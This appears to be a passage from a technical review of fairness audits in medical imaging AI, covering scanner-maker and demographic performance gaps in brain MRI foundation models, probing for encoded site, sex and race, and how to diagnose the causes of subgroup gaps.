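The most detailed recent comparison, *A4-MR* (Dsouza, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), used ordinary patient groups instead. It presented a foundation model pretrained on about 50,000 MRI examinations of 16 body regions and tested it alongside several others. The researchers worked at GE HealthCare, so they were testing their own model and, in part, their employer's scanners.

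The researchers froze each model and trained small classifiers on its features. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI: 1,731 people | Detecting Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment; predicting brain age | Sex, age, field strength |
| Private prostate dataset: 718 examinations | Detecting clinically significant cancer | Scanner maker, race, age |
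| CirrMRI600+: liver scans | Detecting cirrhosis | Sex, age |

In one analysis, a classifier was trained on everyone and its performance was compared between groups. In the other, each classifier was trained on a single group, such as women or Siemens scans, and tested on every group. The 95% intervals were calculated by resampling patients.

With A4-MR, the classifier trained on everyone showed no significant gap on ADNI by sex, age or field strength in any of the three tasks. For Alzheimer's disease, its AUROC was 0.870 in women and 0.892 in men. It was 0.889 in people under 70, 0.888 at ages 70 to 79 and 0.899 at 80 or over. If women and men were about equally common, a rough 95% interval for the sex gap runs from 0.03 in women's favour to 0.07 in men's. This interval excludes an advantage for women as large as the 0.09 that Klingenberg and colleagues found with a different model. The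 result for mild impairment is less informative, because A4-MR's overall AUROC for that task was at best 0.64.

Only two of the other models had significant gaps on ADNI. BrainIAC's AUROC for mild impairment was 0.083 higher in men than in women, and MRI-CORE's AUROC for Alzheimer's disease differed by 0.105 across age groups. These gaps are large, but testing at least five other models on three tasks and three attributes involves at least 45 comparisons. Without correcting for multiple comparisons, about two would look significant by chance.

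The comparison between models may also favour A4-MR. Its Alzheimer's results by sex and age come from a version that uses only features from the hippocampus and nearby structures, a restriction that raised its overall AUROC from 0.805 to 0.881. The researchers ran the outside two-dimensional models on 24 slices per scan and averaged the features, which may have lost detail.

Training on one sex made little difference to A4-MR's results for Alzheimer's disease.

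| Classifier trained on | AUROC in women | AUROC in men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.870 | 0.892 |
| Women only | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Men only | 0.848 | 0.859 |

Neither difference between the two single-sex classifiers was significant, and both classifiers did worse than the one trained on both sexes. Dsouza and colleagues conclude that the classifier needed more data rather than data from a particular sex. By contrast, Larrazabal and colleagues' chest X-ray networks did worse on the sex missing from training. One likely reason for the difference is that A4-MR had already learned from both sexes during pretraining, and only the small classifier on top was restricted to one.

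With MedImageInsight, another of the models, the classifier trained on women was 0.092 worse on women than the one trained on men. A mismatch between training and test patients should have the opposite effect, so there must be another cause, perhaps that there were fewer women with Alzheimer's disease to train on. When predicting brain age, however, every model had a larger error when trained on the other sex.

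### Why one threshold treated groups differently

The same ADNI classifiers' results differed much more between age groups once the researchers set one decision threshold per model. A4-MR detected Alzheimer's disease in 57% of patients under 70 and 83% of those aged 70 or over. It wrongly flagged almost no healthy people in the younger group but 17% in the older one. Every other model also flagged older people more often.

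This is probably because healthy older brains look more like patients' brains, so older people tend to get higher scores whether or not they are ill. As in the earlier invented example of groups A and B, such a shift changes the error rates at a shared threshold but barely affects AUROC within each group.

The threshold's effect also differed by field strength. A4-MR's sensitivity was 14.9 points lower at 3 tesla than at 1.5 tesla, and its false-positive rate was 10.5 points lower. For the other models, sensitivity was 15 to 22 points lower and the false-positive rate was 19 to 26 points lower. But the 1.5 tesla scans came from ADNI's first phase and the 3 tesla scans from later ones, with different image processing and different volunteers. The study therefore can't show whether field strength caused the drops, though a comparison of people scanned at both strengths could.

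Dsouza and colleagues recommend calibrating every model by age and protocol. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a benchmark of models that detect departures from healthy anatomy, also suggests that developers may need to set separate thresholds for different groups. A4-MR's threshold did not shift by sex, but BrainIAC's sensitivity was 29.5 points higher for men.

### The gap between makers was in prostate scans

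Dsouza and colleagues call the scanner's maker the one consistent source of disparity, but they compared makers only on prostate scans. With features from the whole image, all five models had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.10 lower on GE scans than on Siemens scans. Classifiers trained only on GE scans lost 0.10 to 0.18 when tested on Siemens scans. The number of training scans does not explain that loss, because a classifier trained on a mix of both makers' scans did as well as one trained on the same number of Siemens scans.

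Restricting A4-MR to the prostate nearly closed the gap. The model first predicted a box around the gland, then ran again on the image cropped to that box. The gap between makers fell to 0.018 and the loss from training on the other maker fell to 0.010; neither was significant. Cropping also removed the differences between makers at a shared threshold. It excludes the rest of the pelvis and the background, where the two makers' images may differ in ways unrelated to cancer.

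This is good evidence about the cause of the gap, because the crop changed the images but not the patients or their diagnoses. If patients scanned on GE machines had tumours that were harder to detect, the gap should have remained. The result does not prove that the scanners were responsible, because the cropped-out area also shows the patient's body, and patients scanned on the two makers' machines may have differed in build. The researchers did not detect a gap by race, but only 43 of the prostate patients were Black.

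Similar gaps between makers are plausible in brain MRI. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* found that networks can identify the maker from a brain scan with over 98% accuracy in some datasets. *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* tested a classifier that separates good scans from bad. Trained only on Siemens scans, it had a balanced accuracy of 84% on Philips scans and 75% on GE scans. A version trained only on 3 tesla Siemens scans reached 77% on Philips and 73% on GE but only 72% on Siemens machines of other field strengths, so having the same maker in training and testing did not guarantee better performance.

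### A scanner gap in hospital brain scans

*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) found gaps between scanners in brain MRI. The researchers pretrained a model called Neuro-JEPA on 1.55 million scans from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They used T1-weighted scans, T2-weighted scans (in which fluid looks bright) and FLAIR scans (which darken free fluid so that swelling and damaged tissue stand out).

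The researchers compared AUROC by age, sex, race and scanner maker for four conditions: cancer, hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), swelling and dementia. They defined each gap as the highest group's AUROC minus the lowest's. Performance was broadly consistent in most comparisons. The main exceptions were gaps between scanners on T2-weighted and FLAIR scans.

Huang and colleagues attribute these gaps to the pretraining data, which came predominantly from Siemens scanners. That is plausible, since a model trained on fewer GE and Philips images has less opportunity to learn what they look like. But the audit did not test this explanation, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

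The T1-weighted scans came from the same archive, but the researchers do not list them among the exceptions. If the shortage of other makers' scans were enough to cause a gap, the T1-weighted scans should probably show one too, unless their mix of makers was different or T1-weighted images vary less between machines. The A4-MR results also suggest other causes, because five models pretrained on different collections had almost the same GE–Siemens gap on prostate scans. That would be a coincidence if each model's gap came from its own pretraining data.

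The test would also be less precise if one maker supplied few scans. About 1,800 of the FLAIR scans in the NYU data show hydrocephalus, and a fifth of the patients were set aside for testing. If one maker supplied 5% of the test scans, only about 18 of its scans would show the condition. An AUROC of 0.85 would then have a 95% interval of about ±0.11, and measuring the gap as the highest score minus the lowest would exaggerate any chance difference. The scanners may also serve different patients, for example if one is near an emergency department and another is in an outpatient clinic.

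Pretraining the model again with equal numbers of scans from each scanner maker would directly test whether the unequal numbers caused the gap. Huang and colleagues pretrained versions on 30% of the data for other experiments, so running this test on a subset of the data seems feasible.

They also say the gaps reflect realistic differences in the data "rather than systematic model failure". But if too few GE scans in pretraining made the model less accurate on GE machines, that would be a systematic weakness, and hospitals with those machines would have to deal with it.

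Neuro-JEPA also suggests that cropping may have a limited effect on the gaps between scanners. It used only skull-stripped scans and still found gaps. If those gaps are real, at least part of their cause is in the image of the brain itself.

### A quality audit of automatic outlines

Other recent results on brain scans also conflict. *NeuroCBIR* (2026), which describes a system for finding similar brain scans, reports that scanner maker and field strength had almost no effect on its results. *OpenBrain* (2026) found clear differences in an audit of automatically outlined brain regions. It covers 35,838 T1-weighted scans from 607 public datasets.

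Almost none of these scans have hand-drawn outlines, so the developers gave each scan a risk score that can be calculated without them. Three models outlined the regions in every scan. The score averages the scan's percentile ranks on seven measures, including how far the main outline extends outside the brain, how much brightness varies within each region and how much the three models disagree. The developers labelled the quarter of scans with the lowest scores "high confidence" and flagged the quarter with the highest.

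The paper reports the scanner makers and field strengths in each category. The table converts those figures into the share of each group's scans in each category.

| Scans | High confidence | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 25% | 25% |
| Siemens | 28% | 25% |
| Philips and GE | 11% | 35% |
| 1.5 tesla | 7% | 46% |
| 7 tesla | 0% | 69% |

These differences are large, but they do not show that the outlines are less accurate on Philips and GE scans, because the score is only a rough guide to accuracy. In a collection of 101 scans with hand-drawn outlines, the quarter with the lowest risk had an average Dice overlap only 0.015 higher than the whole collection. A noisy scanner could also raise the score by making brightness vary more within a region, even if the outline is correct. However, the check for unusual volumes usually compares a scan with others from the same dataset, so it could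 miss a scanner that makes every brain look larger.

The developers also did not match the groups. People with flagged scans were older on average than those with high-confidence scans (32 vs. 27 years), and more of them were men or had a recorded illness. The scanner's maker was missing for a quarter of the scans. The paper presents the audit as a check on reliability, not as a claim about fairness.

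The scores could still affect fairness if developers use them to choose training data. Philips and GE supplied 22% of all scans, including those with no recorded maker, but only 10% of the high-confidence scans, and no 7 tesla scans were rated high-confidence. A developer who kept only high-confidence scans would therefore train on scans from a less varied set of machines. This caused no obvious harm in the paper's own test, which compared models trained on 1,000 mostly low-risk scans with models trained on 1,000 random ones. In IXI, which has no Siemens scans, Dice overlap was 0.037 higher for the models trained on mostly low-risk scans.

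## What it means that a model can read sex, race or site from a scan

Networks can identify a scanner's maker from a brain scan almost perfectly, and can often predict the patient's sex and race. An attribute is encoded in a model if a classifier can predict it from the model's internal features. Some researchers treat encoding as a warning that the model may work less well for some groups. Others point out that an encoded attribute may have no effect on the diagnosis.

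### How a probe works

Researchers measure encoding with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the features of a frozen model. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed brain MRI models for the site of each scan in these steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes, and run every person's scan through it.
2. At a chosen layer, average each feature over the whole image. This gives one list of 48 to 768 numbers per person, depending on the layer.
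3. Rescale the numbers so that each has the same average and spread across people.
4. Train a logistic regression on 70% of the people. It learns a weight for each number and each site, and picks the site with the highest weighted sum.
5. Calculate its balanced accuracy on the other 30%.
6. Repeat with 50 random splits and average the results.

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 1/2 for two categories but 1/6 for six, so Rahbar corrected for chance. With K categories, the score is

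(balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. With six sites, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.167, so a balanced accuracy of 0.96 becomes a score of (0.96 − 0.167) / 0.833, or about 0.95. For sex, guessing gives 0.5, so the same balanced accuracy becomes a score of 0.92. Age is a number rather than a category, so its score is R², the share of the variation in age that the probe explains.

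### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of encoding often run three claims together.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The attribute is in the scan | A classifier trained on the images predicts it in new people better than chance |
| The model's features keep it | A probe predicts it from the frozen features |
| The model's diagnosis uses it | Removing the attribute's trace changes the diagnosis, and removing as much unrelated information does not |

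A control can check whether a high score comes from a flaw in the test. Souza and colleagues, whose network identified which site a brain scan came from, also randomly assigned their scans to ten made-up sites. Accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing.

The third claim does not follow from the second. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) use coloured shapes to explain why in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. The same point holds for a hypothetical model with two features.

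| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill woman | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Ill man | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| Healthy woman | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy man | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

A probe for sex would score 1, because the difference between the features is positive for women and negative for men. If the model diagnoses disease when the sum of the features is 4 or more, it is right about everyone, and women and men in the same state of health get the same sum. If it instead diagnoses disease when feature 1 is above 2.5, it misses the ill man. The probe scores 1 either way, because the features have not changed.

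Glocker and colleagues conclude that a positive probe result is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute. A negative result is reassuring only if the part of the model that makes the diagnosis is as simple as the probe, because a more complex classifier might use a trace that a linear probe cannot detect.

None of the three claims is about whether a model performs worse for some subgroups than others. A model might use age and be more accurate as a result, since dementia is more common in old age. It might also perform worse in one group for a reason unrelated to encoding, such as blurrier scans.

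### An untrained network encodes site too

Rahbar's August 2026 study compared three versions of one network, SwinUNETR. The first was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans from UK Biobank, the second was pretrained on CT scans, and the third was untrained, with random weights. The test scans came from 546 people at six sites in the first release of ABIDE, and from six different sites in the second release. The table gives the scores at the deepest layer. "Best other" is the highest score for sex, age or autism diagnosis.

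| Network | Site, first release | Best other | Site, second release | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain MRI | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Pretrained on CT | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Untrained | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The untrained network in the last row encoded site as strongly as the pretrained one, and so did untrained networks of two other designs. The pretrained network's encoding of site therefore does not show that pretraining taught it to recognise sites. Even random weights turn differences between images into differences between features.

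A second control left out the network. Rahbar shrank each scan to a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 blocks, each about 14 mm across, and trained the probe on the brightness of the blocks. It scored 0.95 for site, but only 0.33 for sex and 0.07 for age. The site signal was therefore already in the scans, and cleaner pretraining data alone would not remove it. But the study compared only two pretrained models of one design, so it does not rule out that pretraining can strengthen the signal.

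How the scans were prepared probably made site easier to predict. Rahbar did not remove the skull, correct uneven brightness or align the heads, and cropped or padded every scan to the same size. A coarse image could then reveal the site through the position of the head or the width of the padding. But these cannot be the only clues, because Souza and colleagues' network usually identified the right site from scans that were skull-stripped and aligned. They also replaced the images with maps of how much each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a template. These maps contain shape but almost no brightness, and the network was still right 54% of the time.

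Site scores can also reflect differences between the people scanned at each site. Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features, and the site score kept at least 95% of its value. This rules out most of the obvious differences between participants as the explanation, but not unrecorded ones, such as how much people moved in the scanner. Scans of the same people at several sites would settle the question, but ABIDE has none.

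Who each study recruited matters more in an older result. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, pooled scans from 17 studies and trained a classifier to name the study each one came from. It was right 71.5% of the time, against 7.8% expected by chance given the studies' sizes. The classifier used 125 brain volumes and thicknesses rather than the images themselves. Ideally, these measurements would depend only on a person's brain.

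A classifier given only age and sex identified the correct study 37.9% of the time, because some studies recruited children and others older people. Corrected for chance, the accuracies are about 0.69 for brain measurements and 0.33 for age and sex. Recruitment could therefore explain much of the result, but the classifier using brain measurements could often separate the two releases of ABIDE, whose participants are similar in age. The 0.69 is not directly comparable with Rahbar's 0.95, since it is based on plain accuracy, covers more categories and uses measurements instead of images.

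Rahbar's results also show that comparing models with probes on a single split of the data can be misleading. On one random split, a probe for autism diagnosis scored 0.24 on an early layer of the brain-pretrained network and 0.08 on the same layer of the untrained one, but the average difference over 50 splits was only 0.02. Across 30 comparisons for sex, age and diagnosis, the pretrained network scored at least 0.05 higher than the untrained one in one comparison and at least 0.05 lower in nine.

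Pretraining may still help with clinical tasks, because every version predicted the clinical attributes so poorly that the comparison had little chance of finding a benefit. Averaging features over the whole image may also favour site, since a scanner affects the entire image while signs of disease are often local. Results also depended on the layer. In the first release, age was easiest to predict from the middle of the network (R² of about 0.4) and hardest from the deepest layer, which had the highest site scores and is the layer developers most often take features from.

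The pattern was similar in functional MRI from the same collection. A probe on the raw connectivity between brain regions scored 0.81 for site, 0.51 for age, 0.29 for diagnosis and 0.14 for sex. After the data passed through five untrained layers, the site score was still 0.36, while the age score had fallen to zero. Rahbar did not test a pretrained functional MRI model.

### What removing the site signal did

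If a model's diagnosis depends on site, removing the site signal should change it. Rahbar removed the signal from the frozen features in two ways. In the first, he repeatedly trained a linear site classifier and deleted the feature directions it used, which lowered the site score at the deepest layer from 0.94 to 0.07. The second was ComBat, which adjusts the average and spread of each feature at each site, and it lowered the score to zero.

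Removing site information did not reduce classification accuracy. On sites left out of training, balanced accuracy for predicting sex was 0.58 with no removal, 0.63 after deleting the site directions and 0.62 after ComBat, and neither gain was significant. But these features contained very little clinical information to begin with, so the result is weak evidence that removal would be harmless in a good dementia classifier.

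Segmentation was very different. Rahbar trained a decoder to outline brain structures using features from all five stages of the network. The table gives the decoder's Dice overlap at sites left out of training.

| Features removed | Dice overlap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Site directions at the deepest stage only | 0.84 |
| Site directions at all five stages | 0.18 |
| As many random directions | 0.83 |

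Overlap fell most for deep structures. For the hippocampus it dropped from 0.83 to 0.004, compared with a drop from 0.89 to 0.79 for white matter. Rahbar concludes that the directions that carry information about site also carry information about anatomy. Wachinger and colleagues had also warned that harmonisation can easily remove information about the individual.

The conclusion is plausible, but the size of the drop may exaggerate the overlap between site and anatomy. Rahbar deleted the directions after training the decoder, and a decoder retrained without them might recover some accuracy by using other features. The random directions may also have carried less of the variation in the features than the site directions did. A fairer control would delete directions that carry as much variation as the site directions but don't predict site. Before any deletion, the decoder scored 0.84 at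 unfamiliar sites, which shows that features can encode site strongly and still support consistent outlines across scanners.

### Is the demographic signal in anatomy or in contrast?

Sex and race could be predictable from a scan because brains differ between groups or because groups tend to be scanned on different machines. Avci, Achara and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (March 2026). They used a model that splits a scan into two parts. The anatomy part is an image that keeps the brain's structure and suppresses differences in brightness and contrast. The contrast part is a list of 512 numbers produced by a network that learned to match scans to the machine settings recorded with them.

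The researchers then trained networks to predict sex, race (Black or white) and age from the original scan, the anatomy image or the contrast numbers. The table shows balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Sex: scan | Sex: anatomy | Sex: contrast | Race: scan | Race: anatomy | Race: contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | OASIS-3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
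| ADNI | ADNI | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| HCP | HCP | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| OASIS-3 | ADNI | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| ADNI | OASIS-3 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| HCP | OASIS-3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

Models predicted sex about as well from anatomy images as from the original scans, and usually kept most of their ability to predict race. Predictions from contrast were less accurate within each dataset and often no better than guessing on another. We would expect this if the links between scanner settings and patients' sex or race are coincidences particular to each dataset, while differences in anatomy hold across datasets.

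The evidence is strongest for sex. The ADNI figures for race are erratic because only 84 participants were Black. A network trained on OASIS-3 predicted race from ADNI's anatomy images better (0.99) than one trained on ADNI itself (0.82), probably because the ADNI-trained network had so few Black participants to learn from.

Contrast was less informative about age than the paper suggests. Judging by the spread of ages, guessing the average age for everyone would miss by about 7.3 years in OASIS-3, 5.8 in ADNI and 2.8 in HCP. Predictions from contrast missed by 6.3, 5.6 and 2.8 years, so they were clearly better than guessing the average only in OASIS-3.

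The separation was also incomplete. A probe on the anatomy images still picked the right group of scanner settings out of 15 for 42.5% of scans, compared with 6.7% by chance. The contrast numbers explained 81% of the variation in head size, and the recorded settings explained 74% without any image. Avci and colleagues suggest that settings were correlated with the kinds of people scanned. Since men have larger heads on average, some of the sex signal in contrast could come from that correlation or from leftover anatomy. But the researchers used a smaller network for contrast than for images, which may have understated what contrast can predict.

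If the signal is mainly anatomical, making images from different scanners look alike will not remove it, and taking it out could also remove signs of disease. Avci and colleagues note that finding a demographic signal does not by itself imply harmful bias.

Frozen models differ in how much of the signal they keep. Rahbar's probes predicted sex poorly, whereas Avci and colleagues trained whole networks to predict it. But Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, predicted sex from frozen features with a balanced accuracy of up to 90.9% in OASIS-2 and 95.5% in MIRIAD, or 0.82 and 0.91 after correcting for chance. A low probe score for one model therefore doesn't show that the scans lack the attribute. All five of the models in the 2026 study were pretrained, so it cannot show whether an untrained model would have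 done as well.

### The case for treating encoding as a warning

Much of the concern about models encoding attributes such as race goes back to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. The networks' AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from other hospitals. The study did not include brain MRI.

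The researchers could not find a simple explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. Networks did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and they also worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues argue that such a signal would be very hard to remove and that developers should check performance by race, and their results support both points. They also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race, but their results do not show this. They combined evidence that networks can predict race with earlier evidence that diagnostic models have racial gaps, but did not test whether the ability to predict race causes those gaps. They acknowledge that the study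 did not establish any new gaps in performance.

Race is harder to predict from some kinds of image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that predictions of age and sex from heart ultrasound videos worked at a second institution, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

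In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) measured both encoding and performance in a frozen foundation model and in an ordinary network trained on the dataset they used for testing. They reduced each model's features to a few main directions of variation and compared groups along the three most related to disease. Ten of the 12 comparisons by sex and race showed significant differences in the foundation model, compared with four of 12 in the ordinary network.

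The foundation model also had larger performance gaps between patient groups, even after the researchers balanced the test set by race, age and disease frequency. They measured performance as sensitivity minus false-positive rate. The foundation model's score was about 7–8% below the all-group average for women on the label "no finding", and about 11–12% below it for detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients.

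This is a better reason for concern than a probe result alone, because the differences between groups lay along the same directions as disease. Glocker and colleagues also note that developers who freeze a foundation model cannot correct how it produces features. But the study compared only two models, and they differed in much more than encoding. The foundation model's X-rays came mostly from India, its weights stayed frozen, and it performed worse overall. Any of these differences could have caused the gaps.

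Yang and colleagues found a correlation between encoding and performance gaps across many X-ray networks. This is stronger support for using encoding as a warning sign. Encoding can serve that purpose without causing the gaps, as long as it predicts them reliably.

### The case that encoding alone does not show harm

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari tested a different consequence of encoding. "Exposure" here means the risk that an attacker can work out that a patient's X-rays were in the training data. The researchers trained small classifiers on the features of three frozen models. In one dataset, how strongly the features encoded a patient's sex, race or age had almost no relation to that patient's risk in any of 72 tests. This is good evidence about privacy, but it does not show that encoding is harmless to fairness.

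A model can encode a patient's sex strongly without underdiagnosing one sex more than the other, where underdiagnosis means labelling sick people healthy. One model in the study encoded sex almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, yet underdiagnosis rates were nearly equal for women and men. Underdiagnosis did differ by age, and that gap shrank when the researchers erased the information about sex, race and age that a linear classifier could use.

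| | First model (BiomedCLIP) | Second model (RAD-DINO) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra underdiagnosis under age 40, before erasure | 16.7 points | 13.6 points |
| Extra underdiagnosis under age 40, after erasure | 5.4 points | 10.1 points |
| AUROC for age after erasure, more complex probe | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The comparison group is patients aged 60 to 80. The gap shrank more in the model that retained less age information after erasure, as expected if the classifiers were using that information, but two models are too few to establish a pattern. Erasure lowered overall AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. In the first model, it also moved the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 or over from slightly below the comparison group's to slightly above it. A control that erased the same amount of unrelated information would make the result more convincing.

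In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a classifier uses patient attributes, with 230,697 X-rays and 24 attributes. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the model's features that the attribute could linearly predict, retrained the classifier and measured how far its AUROC fell.

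| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Fall in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict but contributed almost nothing to the diagnoses, while heart failure was harder to predict and contributed the most. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in its contribution, and the strength of its encoding in the model explained very little more. This is persuasive evidence against judging a model by its probe scores. However, the method removes only linear information, and a more complex classifier could still predict sex from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.97.

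Kim and colleagues also found that removing race barely changed the gap in AUROC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. They take this as evidence that the gap did not come from the model's use of race, but the test could hardly have given a different result. For an attribute with a few categories, their method subtracts each group's average features from those of its members. In a linear classifier, this shifts every score in a group by the same amount, so the ranking within the group, and therefore its AUROC, stays the same unless retraining changes the weights.

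As in the earlier example of groups A and B, such a shift can change sensitivity without affecting the AUROC within either group. If the removal closed a gap in sensitivity, an audit that measured only AUROC would therefore miss it. This may be why Askari and Golnari, who compared error rates at a threshold, found an effect on fairness and Kim and colleagues did not. The two studies also focused on different attributes.

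The racial gap may be partly due to chance. For each model and finding, Kim and colleagues subtracted the score of the worst of four racial groups from that of the best, then averaged these differences. When they instead averaged each group's AUROC across models and findings, the group averages ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

### Which experiment would decide it for brain MRI?

The two sides make different claims, so one experiment cannot test both. To test the first claim, that encoding is a useful warning, researchers would train many Alzheimer's classifiers that encode sex, age and scanner to different degrees, as Yang and colleagues did for X-rays, then check whether those with higher probe scores have larger performance gaps between groups in an external cohort. If they don't, a probe score is no substitute for comparing groups directly. Each probe would need Rahbar's two controls,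 an untrained network and the raw image, to show whether any difference comes from the model or was already in the scans.

The second claim is that a model's use of an encoded attribute causes a performance gap between groups. For site, the best test is a travelling study like those described earlier. Nobody can do the equivalent for sex or race, so researchers would have to erase the attribute from the model's features instead. They would then retrain the classifier, use a complex probe to confirm that the attribute is gone, and compare sensitivity and false-positive rates at one threshold, as well as AUROC. As a control, they would repeat the test after removing other feature directions with as much variance instead.

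If the gap shrank after the erasure but not in the control, the model's use of the attribute would be the likely cause. If the gap stayed the same and the complex probe did no better than chance, the cause would have to be something else, such as later diagnosis in one group. In brain MRI, erasing age or sex may well remove signs of disease too, which would lower accuracy for everyone. If the gap closed only because the model became less accurate for the better-performing group, the test would not show whether use of the attribute had caused the gap.

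Both versions of the classifier would be tested on the same patients, which makes a change in the performance gap between groups easier to measure than the gap itself. ADNI probably has enough patients to try this for sex, but too few Black participants to try it for race.

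## Finding the cause of a gap

A subgroup gap shows that a model works less well for some patients, but not why. Adding more men to the training data will help if the model had too few men to learn from, but not if doctors misdiagnosed many of the men, because the new cases would probably contain the same errors.

### Five possible causes and their signs

| Cause | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| Too few training cases from the group | Performance in the group rises as developers add cases from it |
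| A shortcut tied to the group | The gap changes when test cases break or reverse the link between group and diagnosis |
| Real differences in anatomy or disease course | The gap remains even after training on plenty of cases from the group |
| Worse diagnoses in the group | The gap changes when experts diagnose the same people again |
| Worse images of the group | The gap shrinks when auditors compare scans of similar quality |

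Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, separate a shortage of cases from a task that is harder in one group. They split a model's expected error in each group into three parts:

expected squared error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is how far the average prediction, over many possible training sets, lies from the best possible one. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Irreducible error would remain even with the best possible model, because the scan does not contain enough information. A shortage of cases can affect only bias and variance. Developers can therefore train on increasing numbers of cases and plot each group's performance. If the curve for the worse group is still rising, more cases should help. If it has levelled off below the other group's, the task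 is probably harder in that group, and the model may need different information, such as another type of scan.

If a shortage of training cases causes the gap, a model should also do better on whichever group has more of them. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) looked for this pattern across six findings in two chest X-ray datasets and mostly did not find it. In one dataset, for example, networks detected collapsed lungs better in men regardless of the share of women in the training data.

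Differences in how accurately groups are diagnosed are harder to spot because they affect the test data as well as the training data. Suppose a model is right about 90% of people in each of two groups, but 10% of the recorded diagnoses in one group are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy in that group would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so an auditor would find an 8-point gap that does not exist. Systematic errors in the diagnoses can instead hide a real gap, as described earlier.

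The way staff take an image can also contribute to a gap. Lotfinia and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study that reduced a racial gap in missed disease by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view. A similar test in brain MRI would set a separate threshold for each scanner or protocol.

### Why identical data can call for different remedies

*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) traces dataset bias to three kinds of difference between groups. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in one group. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in each group. In an annotation disparity, doctors or software label the groups by different standards. In all three, knowing a person's group helps to predict the label even when the signs of disease are the same, so a model that can recognise the group from the scan will learn to use that information.

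In an invented example, a dataset contains 100 women and 100 men with the same moderate shrinkage of the hippocampus. Sixty of the women and 40 of the men have a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Each of these explanations fits the numbers:

| Explanation | Disparity | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common in women | Prevalence | Let the model use sex |
| The study recruited too few healthy women | Prevalence | Rebalance the data or recruit more healthy women |
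| Women develop the disease with less shrinkage | Presentation | Let the model learn a different pattern for each sex |
| Doctors missed the disease in 20 of the men | Annotation | Diagnose everyone again by one standard |

Collecting more data in the same way would not help to choose between them, because the proportions would stay at 60% and 40%. Choosing requires outside knowledge of how the study recruited and diagnosed people. If doctors missed 20 men, letting the model use sex would teach it to miss such men too. But if the disease really is more common in women, hiding sex from the model would make its risk estimates less accurate for everyone.

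Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a difference should also exist in the hospitals that will use the model. Their example from brain MRI is age, which a model should use because its link with Alzheimer's disease exists everywhere. For some presentation disparities, such as when hospitals in one region scan patients at a later stage of disease, the only general remedy they know of is collecting better data. They acknowledge that real datasets may have several disparities at once, which few existing methods can handle.

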